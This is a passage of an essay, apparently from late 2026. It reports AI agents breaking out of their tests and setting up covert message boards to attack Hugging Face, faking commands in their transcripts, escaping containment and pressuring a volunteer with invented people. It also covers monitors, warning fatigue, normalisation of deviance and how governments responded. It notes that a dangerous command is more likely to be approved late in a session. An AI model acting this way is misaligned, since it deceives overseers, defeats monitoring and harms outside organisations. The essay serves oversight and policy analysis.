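An AI's behavior can also serve as a warning when the AI isn't planning a takeover. It may break the rules for a small prize, such as a better test score, and not care whether people find out. The agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved this way. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the attack, calls it a major warning shot. She thinks it was more than halfway from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

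But Cotra is not sure people will get another warning as clear. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had tried. Later agents may hide what they do better, and companies may play down what they find. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

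One commenter objected that most routes to a takeover would still be closed by then. Another replied that the hidden operation would be only the first step, after which the agents would have to disable the monitoring and recruit newer models, then wait while the company and governments handed more work to AI. A long sequence gives people more chances to notice, though fewer if the agents disable the monitoring early.

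### Eight weeks of missed signs

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which its models had never solved. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But agents stuck on problems they could not solve found a way to leave each other messages in an internal software store and to reach the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

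According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. Security staff closed one hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI caught them on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity. By then agents had been running code on Hugging Face's servers for eight days, and nearly eight weeks had passed since the first signs in May.

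In May, somebody noticed the problem, but the people who could have stopped it did not find out. In July, security staff repaired a fault without finding its cause. OpenAI also had effective automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it ran them mainly on work it considered riskier. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI could not rely on its other agents to raise the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although they realised it was outside their task and unethical. Some agents refused to take part, but OpenAI discovered the attack through an ordinary security alert. This weakens the case for expecting one AI to expose another's plot.

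Disclosure was faster. OpenAI announced its role two days after the alert, though it may have had little choice, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in on 16 July. The first announcement covered only a small part of the problem. As OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity more widely, it notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*.

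### Finding out why

OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work on its premises for a total of six days and gave them more than a thousand full transcripts. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, because the agents wrongly believed it would check that they had got the answers honestly. Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their problems, but they had found a way to work out every answer within hours.

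The investigators also found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had faked parts of the transcript by appearing to run one command while running another. These fakes were small tests, but they were in the records people use to reconstruct an incident. If later agents become good at this, the detection and investigation steps could fail together.

The investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July, and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able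 to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove some of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

OpenAI may have taught its models some of this behaviour in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and sometimes earned rewards for it.

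The explanation people accept also affects which remedy they choose. One commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish their tasks. If so, rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible should help a lot, and OpenAI is now expanding this kind of training. But some agents ruined their own chances to run experiments for the group. A model that readily reports that its own task is impossible might still help others cheat, so OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

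### Pauses that companies can end themselves

OpenAI stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the incident. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

The incident was only part of the reason for the pause. The August announcement also cites Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI had evidence that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September.

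The new measures fitted the failure quite well. OpenAI now monitors reasoning in all training and testing where its stronger models use tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's earlier measures did not stop an internal model from getting out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model used a gap in OpenAI's internet filtering, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Within about a week, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. It resumed on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October, saying that it had tightened security and barred internet access, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier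 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such weaknesses deliberately is much better than learning about them from a victim, but each round of repairs has so far left more to find.

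Containment has probably improved more than the models' behaviour. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to plant malicious code without permission in software that other people rely on.

Nothing obliges OpenAI to keep any of these measures. In August it was already rewriting the policy that sets its safety thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

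Outsiders cannot easily verify a voluntary pause. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reports that sceptics wondered whether "safety" might become an excuse for training runs that were going badly. 刘 also reports that some OpenAI investors were disappointed with the company's revenue, which was well below Anthropic's, and that its quarterly operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. A company in that position has strong reasons to end a pause early and can do so without anyone's permission.

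### The same lesson in several places

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in a hacking test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models and with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

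The agents' behaviour began on 25 July. A security alert exposed it on 28 July, and the Institute stopped the runs within about an hour and published an account a week later. This was the quickest and most open response of the year, but the Institute had missed an earlier chance to prevent the incident. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and that experience made a dangerous practice look safe. By its own account, it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. On 21 July, it had published a finding that models cheated in all its hacking evaluations.

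AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations for about nine weeks. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most testing after restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they ran, and changing how it designed them. On 23 October, AISI published a further study of why the agent behaved as it did. All seven steps seem to have worked in this case, though it is too early to know whether the changes will last.

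Because of the pause, the British government could not run some of its most important tests just as OpenAI was deciding that Astra was unusually dangerous. The Institute also depends on companies for access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that neither company was going to let the Institute test its new models. The Institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, but it had no power to insist on access.

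Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during safety tests in July. In early August, Meta said a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company mistakenly gave it internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Police called the two months it took to detect and report this "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The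 British institute had published a lesson about internet access nine weeks earlier. Anthropic may have tightened some controls in between, but a simple lesson seems to have spread slowly among organisations that were all paying attention.

### What governments did

Governments mostly asked companies to cooperate or provide information. The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, though several of the governments' steps also had other causes.

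| Response | Time after 21 July | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|
| White House completes a framework for testing models' hacking abilities | 2 weeks | Voluntary |
| OpenAI announces its first training pause | 4 weeks | Voluntary |
| Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | 5 weeks | Binding demand for evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute resumes most testing with new controls | 10 weeks | Voluntary |
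| President Trump announces an AI task force | 11 weeks | Creates no rules by itself |
| Anthropic announces its suspension of live internet access | 11 weeks | Voluntary |
| Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | 12 weeks | Binding demand for evidence |
| Congress passes a law on the most advanced AI | Had not happened after 19 weeks | Would be binding |

The White House framework came quickly partly because officials had already begun work on it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary. OpenAI also voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay Astra.

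CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection investigation sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Companies have to obey the subpoenas, which may uncover facts they would rather keep private, but the subpoenas do not force them to adopt safeguards.

President Trump seems to have moved quickly some way towards believing warnings about AI, but without accepting the kind of measure they might require. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Warnings from inside the industry drew a lot of attention that month. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Trump announced the task force on 4 October. In November he accepted that AI's dangers needed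 careful management, but told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported.

By 10 August, some members of Congress were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI capabilities keep doubling every four months, they will double four or five times in that period.

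### The weakest step

There were many incidents in 2026, and organisations disclosed them fairly quickly once they understood what had happened. At least some of these incidents would have been hard to hide, because they involved Hugging Face, GitHub volunteers and the Philadelphia police, who were all outside the organisations running the tests. A company might be slower to reveal an incident that happened entirely on its own computers, so quick disclosure may not continue.

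Detection was poor at first, but the remedy is fairly clear and the companies have an incentive to pay for it. Investigation was better than outsiders had reason to expect, though it depended on OpenAI's permission. The measures addressed known failures but kept missing new ones.

The last step looks weakest. More than four months after the attack, no new American law required a company to monitor its agents, admit investigators or stay paused until someone outside the company agreed it was safe to continue. Voluntary measures are still valuable, because companies introduced them long before Congress could have passed a law. But a company is most likely to drop them when it is losing to its rivals, which is also when it will be most tempted to take risks.

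The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, led to lasting regulation. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Investigators traced the blackout to causes that included untrimmed trees and a failed alarm system, and recommended making the standards compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the rules became enforceable in June 2007 and are still in force.

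In February 2011, cold weather shut down power stations across Texas and led to rolling blackouts. Federal investigators identified the cause within months and recommended better protection against freezing, as officials had after a similar freeze in 1989. Texas let power companies decide whether to do most of the work. In February 2021, a worse freeze left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Texas made winter protection compulsory only after that storm.

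After both the 2003 and 2011 blackouts, people identified the problem, explained it and published a sensible remedy. The 2003 blackout was much larger, and Congress had already been considering compulsory standards for years. The 2011 blackouts were mild enough for people to move on. The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the 2011 blackouts in that they did little lasting harm that anybody has found.

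Even in the successful case, enforceable rules came 46 months after the blackout, long enough for more than eleven doublings at AI's recent pace. Congress could move faster if it had rules ready to adopt, as it did in 2005. The measures that OpenAI and the British institute worked out in 2026, such as live monitoring and a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert, could serve as a first draft.

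## How people and organisations get used to capable AI

Texas moved on after one mild disaster in 2011. With AI, people may see dozens of mild incidents before a serious one and react less to each. Four processes can cause this habituation, and they affect different people:

- Operators check a machine less because it keeps getting things right.
- Staff ignore an alarm because it is usually false.
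- An organisation accepts a fault because the fault has not hurt anybody yet.
- The public stops remarking on something because it has been around for a few years.

### Automation complacency

*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand. An automatic system monitored the engines, and the volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only job was to watch the engines missed very little.

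*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that operators become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't overcome it. Someone who answers email while an AI agent works is in much the same position as the volunteers, and someone supervising ten agents is in a worse position.

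Checking less can still be sensible if the AI has improved enough that fewer dangerous mistakes get through. Suppose an AI makes 10 dangerous mistakes per 1,000 tasks and its reviewer catches half of them, so five get through. If a better version makes only one per 1,000 tasks, about one gets through even if the reviewer gets bored and catches only 5%.

This reasoning assumes that the mistakes are accidents and do no more damage than before. An AI with hidden aims could wait until the reviewer had stopped looking. People playing chess against a much stronger opponent suspect that an apparent blunder is a trap, but they rarely check a calculator's arithmetic. Although some of the chess player's suspicion would be wise with a very capable AI, people tend to trust an AI that is nearly always right as they would a calculator.

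Psychologists know a fairly good remedy for complacency, which is to hand control back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the remedy's effect in a computer simulation of human attention. The remedy will be harder to use with advanced AI. A pilot can fly the plane for ten minutes, but few people could take over halfway through a large programming project that an agent had designed by itself.

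### Warning fatigue

False alarms make people respond less to true ones. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

When danger is rare, nearly all of even a good monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose AI agents take a million actions, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor flags all ten, but also flags 1% of the harmless actions, adding about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Someone who dismisses every alarm will be right about 99.9% of the time but will miss all ten dangerous actions.

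Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives a more direct example. It can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This alone is weak evidence that users don't read them, because most commands are harmless. To test this, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

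The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They rejected about 17% of those that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. An agent trying to do something forbidden would therefore have a better chance of approval if it waited until late in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Some of the fall may also come from hasty testers getting through more requests. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check. But about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session, so fatigue cannot be the main problem, and many testers probably arrived with the habit of clicking "yes".

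Users may pay more attention if they are asked for approval less often. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may be because users dislike the design, not because they see a danger, but users do seem to read the plans.

### Normalisation of deviance

Complacent operators aren't paying attention, but an organisation can also get used to a danger that its experts are studying closely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

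Cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The designers had expected no damage to these rings, but in 1981, on the second shuttle flight, gas eroded one of them. Engineers investigated and concluded that the joint had enough margin to tolerate the erosion. Damage was worse on later flights, and each time the engineers investigated and accepted it again, using the damage they had already accepted as the standard. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold. They could not prove their case with the data they had, and managers overruled them.

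Vaughan found that people at NASA had followed the rules, though she had expected to find managers breaking them under pressure. They had made a series of decisions that each looked reasonable given the one before. Even after the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers got used to foam hitting the shuttle during launch, and in 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia, killing another seven people.

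The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake before its July incident by continuing to allow open internet access because this had been acceptable with weaker models. Developers can gradually accept worse behaviour in the same way if they judge each model against the previous one. Suppose a company releases a new model only if it breaks rules at most 10% more often than its predecessor. After ten releases, the newest model could break rules 2.6 times as often as the original, although every model had passed.

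### Shifting baselines

The public can get used to a change without deciding to. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied which temperatures Americans find worth mentioning. Using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016, they compared how often people posted about the weather in places with different temperature histories.

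People posted more when the weather was extreme for the place and season. But where unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, it no longer prompted extra posts. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially the more recent of those years. If this continues, Americans will not clearly notice global warming even if emissions are very high. In about a quarter of the years this century, the weather would seem cooler than they expected.

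The weather still bothered people after they had stopped remarking on it. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years.

People can still notice a change when it breaks a record. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyses a survey of about 1,600 people and finds that those who had experienced more record-breaking days noticed more excessive heat. But the record days did not significantly change their beliefs about climate change. Similarly, people might be impressed when AI solves a famous problem without changing their minds about its dangers.

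Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people's idea of normal AI changes, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose people compare the newest AI with what they used a year ago. If capability doubles every four months, the newest AI always seems eight times as capable as normal, whether it can barely write a short program or can run a company. The danger may therefore grow every year without people becoming any more surprised.

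### Why an uneventful record misleads

Experience without serious failures strengthens all four processes, and it does justify some reassurance. Suppose people use an AI model a million times and nothing goes seriously wrong. If the chance of a disaster in each use is *p*, the chance of having no disasters is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. This falls below 5% once *p* is above about three in a million, so people can be fairly confident that *p* is lower than that. In general, *n* uneventful uses rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*.

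Even a failure rate of three in a million would mean 300 disasters a day if people used the model 100 million times a day. The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and that future uses will resemble past ones. NASA's 24 successful shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight ruled out only failure rates above about 12%. None of those missions had launched in such cold weather, so they were even weaker evidence about that flight.

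An older model's record of uneventful use may be no evidence at all of how a successor with new options will behave. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a certain family of models would switch off its own monitoring if it could. The old model has no access to the monitoring system, but the new one will. Without access, a model that would switch it off is just as likely to produce a million uneventful uses as a model that wouldn't, so the estimate should stay at 20% however many uses there are. In practice, people are likely to feel safer as the count rises.

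An old model's record is more informative if the model had similar but smaller opportunities to misbehave, such as files it could have read without permission. Developers should therefore count how often a model passed up a real opportunity to misbehave, rather than how often people used the model.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users let an AI agent run without approvals more often, but also interrupt it more. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. These findings seem to only partly fit the prediction from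 complacency research that people supervise AI agents less as they gain experience.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, and it counts against the simplest account of habituation. But users interrupted most often, in 32% of cases, to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention to whether they would get the program they wanted. The testers who approved dangerous commands may have been paying attention to the same thing.

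The comparison has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never wanted. Anthropic studied one product, used mostly by programmers, in late 2025 and early 2026.

People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, people seemed to be involved in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands. Later figures for Claude Code suggest that the trend has continued. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and most of these rules were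 broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Expertise gives people some protection against over-reliance on AI. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, although they could have rated the mammograms without help.

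### GPT-2 and the warning that looked false

Developers can contribute to warning fatigue by being cautious too early. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and the model was weak by later standards.

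OpenAI released the model in stages because it did not know how people would use it. It watched what happened and became less cautious when the evidence was good. Cautious developers should sometimes find that their precautions were unnecessary, so this outcome does not show that OpenAI was wrong to be careful.

A reasonable precaution and a silly one can look the same afterwards. If a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, waiting may be well worth it, even though nine times out of ten nothing would have happened. Over ten independent cases, there is a 65% chance that at least one would have gone badly, but critics who have seen nine false alarms may be very confident that the tenth is false too. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the probability beforehand, along with what would change their minds. People could then check whether about one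 in ten of the 10% warnings came true, instead of counting the other nine as mistakes.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 does not seem to have made later restraint impossible. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in 2026, many organisations still joined Project Glasswing. They could see for themselves the software flaws the model had found, whereas OpenAI had mostly asked people to imagine how GPT-2 might be misused.

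### The public is still worried

If people were losing their fear of AI as they got used to it, concern should have fallen as use grew. Several series of polls can show whether it did. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good. In April 2023 YouGov asked whether people were concerned that AI would end the human race, and MarketingProfs reports YouGov's result for late 2024.

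| Share of American adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46% | 36% | – | – |

Concern about AI jumped in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Pew's figure has barely moved since. Gallup's and YouGov's figures fell, which looks like people getting used to AI, but Gallup's had almost returned to its earlier level by 2026, and YouGov found fear of extinction rising again after March 2025.

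Familiarity with AI has not reassured people either. In Gallup's surveys, opinion of AI has worsened fastest among adults under 30, 47% of whom now say it does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, yet majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) similarly reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. In the late 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of all respondents.

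Polls from autumn 2026 show strong support for caution about AI. In late September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In addition, 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

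Answers to such questions depend a good deal on the wording. Being concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival is milder than being concerned that it will end humanity, so Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that fear has doubled since late 2024. Both polls also followed weeks of warnings from people inside the industry. Because wording matters, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The negative group was larger than the positive group in every survey, though its size varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

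In September, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was close to what the Quinnipiac University Poll had found in March, although the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents had happened in between. So the public is not losing its fear of AI, at least in the United States. But polls measure what people say when asked. The Twitter users in the weather study were still uncomfortable after they had stopped remarking on the cold. People could likewise stay worried about AI for years while each new incident gets less attention and leads fewer of them to call their representatives.

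### Two ways for AI to become ordinary

People could come to see AI as they see nuclear power, as an ordinary technology that nearly everybody agrees needs extensive safety measures. This might happen after a large but not global disaster like Chernobyl, or because AI controls things that people already protect carefully, such as the electricity grid. Strict rules would then seem like a normal part of using AI, and people could follow them without being frightened.

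On the other path, AI gradually spreads into everything, no catastrophe follows, and people who still worry come to look alarmist. Some who have thought about gradual takeoff find this path more plausible. Each more capable system that causes no catastrophe is some evidence that the danger is lower than people feared, so those who stop worrying have some reason to. But they are wrong to apply that evidence to systems with options that the earlier ones lacked.

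Gradual progress also removes the obvious moment for asking whether to continue. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, physicists reviewed whether it could destroy the Earth. Both events had a planned date, so people knew when they needed an answer. If AI improves a little every month, no single month may seem to justify such a review. Developers and governments can create the moment by setting a threshold in advance and agreeing not to cross it until the review is finished. They then have to keep the threshold where it is, which NASA failed to do with damage to the space shuttle's O-rings.

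By late 2026, the United States had followed each path only partway. Most people want strict rules, as they do for nuclear power, but Congress has not passed any for the most advanced AI. The nuclear industry's history is not entirely encouraging, since it adopted many of its strictest practices only after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### Who has to stay watchful

It matters less if ordinary users relax than if the others do. Their attention helps prevent everyday harm, such as deleted files and stolen passwords, but they will seldom be able to stop a dangerous system. The 1,053 testers also show that a person who approves one command after another provides little protection. Boredom does not make an automated check less reliable, but somebody still has to find out what it misses.

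Most of that work falls to developers, who are unusually likely to get used to capable AI. If the first dangerous AI appears inside a laboratory, the people best placed to notice it will be those who have used capable AI longest and trusted it with the most. Anthropic's staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Automated checks are now the default for the company's own staff too. These may well be good decisions for ordinary programming, but they would be worse if the agent were training its successor.

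Laboratories can test how alert their staff are. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A laboratory could similarly plant harmless imitations of sabotage in its agents' work and publish the share its staff caught. If that share fell from 60% to 20% over a year, the laboratory would know it had a problem before real sabotage exposed it. Frequent tests would also give staff more failures to catch, which helps because people grow complacent when a system almost never fails.

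Regulators can rely less on alertness by making important checks compulsory. An inspector who has to test every model above a fixed level of capability will do so whether or not a particular model seems alarming. Regulators should compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the models of 2024, as well as with its predecessor, because otherwise they could approve ten small deteriorations in a row.

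Voters need to notice much less, but they have to care enough to make politicians keep the rules when the rules become expensive. Their concern is widespread, but it may be dividing along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If worrying about AI becomes a sign of belonging to one side, many people on the other may dismiss the next warning because of who is giving it.

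## How earlier AI strains the institutions that must respond

Alert regulators and worried voters can do little unless agencies, courts, newspapers and universities work well enough to turn concern into action. Weaker AI can leave these institutions with more to read, less agreement about the facts, less time for rare dangers and fewer experts. Qureshi (2026) argues in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that rapid automation would make AI's other dangers more likely and harder to handle, and that nobody should assume existing institutions will cope.

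Some of this strain is already measurable, but it is much harder to tell whether the strain has made anyone less able to respond to dangerous AI.

### More to read than anyone can check

Editors, courts and agencies have long relied on the effort of writing to limit what they receive. Suppose a scientific paper takes its author 200 hours to write and a moderator 20 minutes to check. One moderator can then keep up with 600 authors who work the same hours. If AI cuts the writing to 20 hours, one moderator can keep up with only 60. Even a small excess creates a backlog that keeps growing. An office that can check 1,000 items a week and receives 1,100 will be more than 5,000 behind after a year.

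arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review), has unusually good figures. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so they took about eight years to double. They then nearly doubled again in two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. According to CERN Courier, rejection rates have climbed, and the number of papers that arXiv holds back for review has climbed faster still.

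On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a temporary measure while it improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit. The cap also can't prevent submissions from rising if more people each submit one paper.

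Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on how much spare time its volunteers have, when a researcher with AI tools may get from a question to a result in days. The cap will delay some good work, but if arXiv accepted everything, every reader would have to do the checking that one moderator does now.

Researchers share much of their work on AI safety through arXiv. Its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years by Avasthi's account, so warnings may become harder to find there. According to Cohen (2026), the director of SocArXiv, that smaller server for social science turned away most papers on AI topics, including theories about the future of AI, for about three months from November 2025. This was meant to relieve its moderators and allow time to write a policy. A similar pause in the future could delay urgently needed research.

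Courts have a milder version of the problem. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred cases in which someone filed material that AI had invented, often citations of nonexistent judgments. A judge who finds one such citation has to check all the others. Several hundred is a tiny share of the millions of cases that courts handle, but the list leaves out any inventions that judges failed to notice.

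Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments even before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student with automated software had sent 7.7 million of them. Many of the fakes repeated the same few texts, so investigators could spot them. AI can now give each fake comment its own wording and arguments, so an agency that consults the public on AI rules may be unable to tell what the public thinks.

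### Less agreement about the facts

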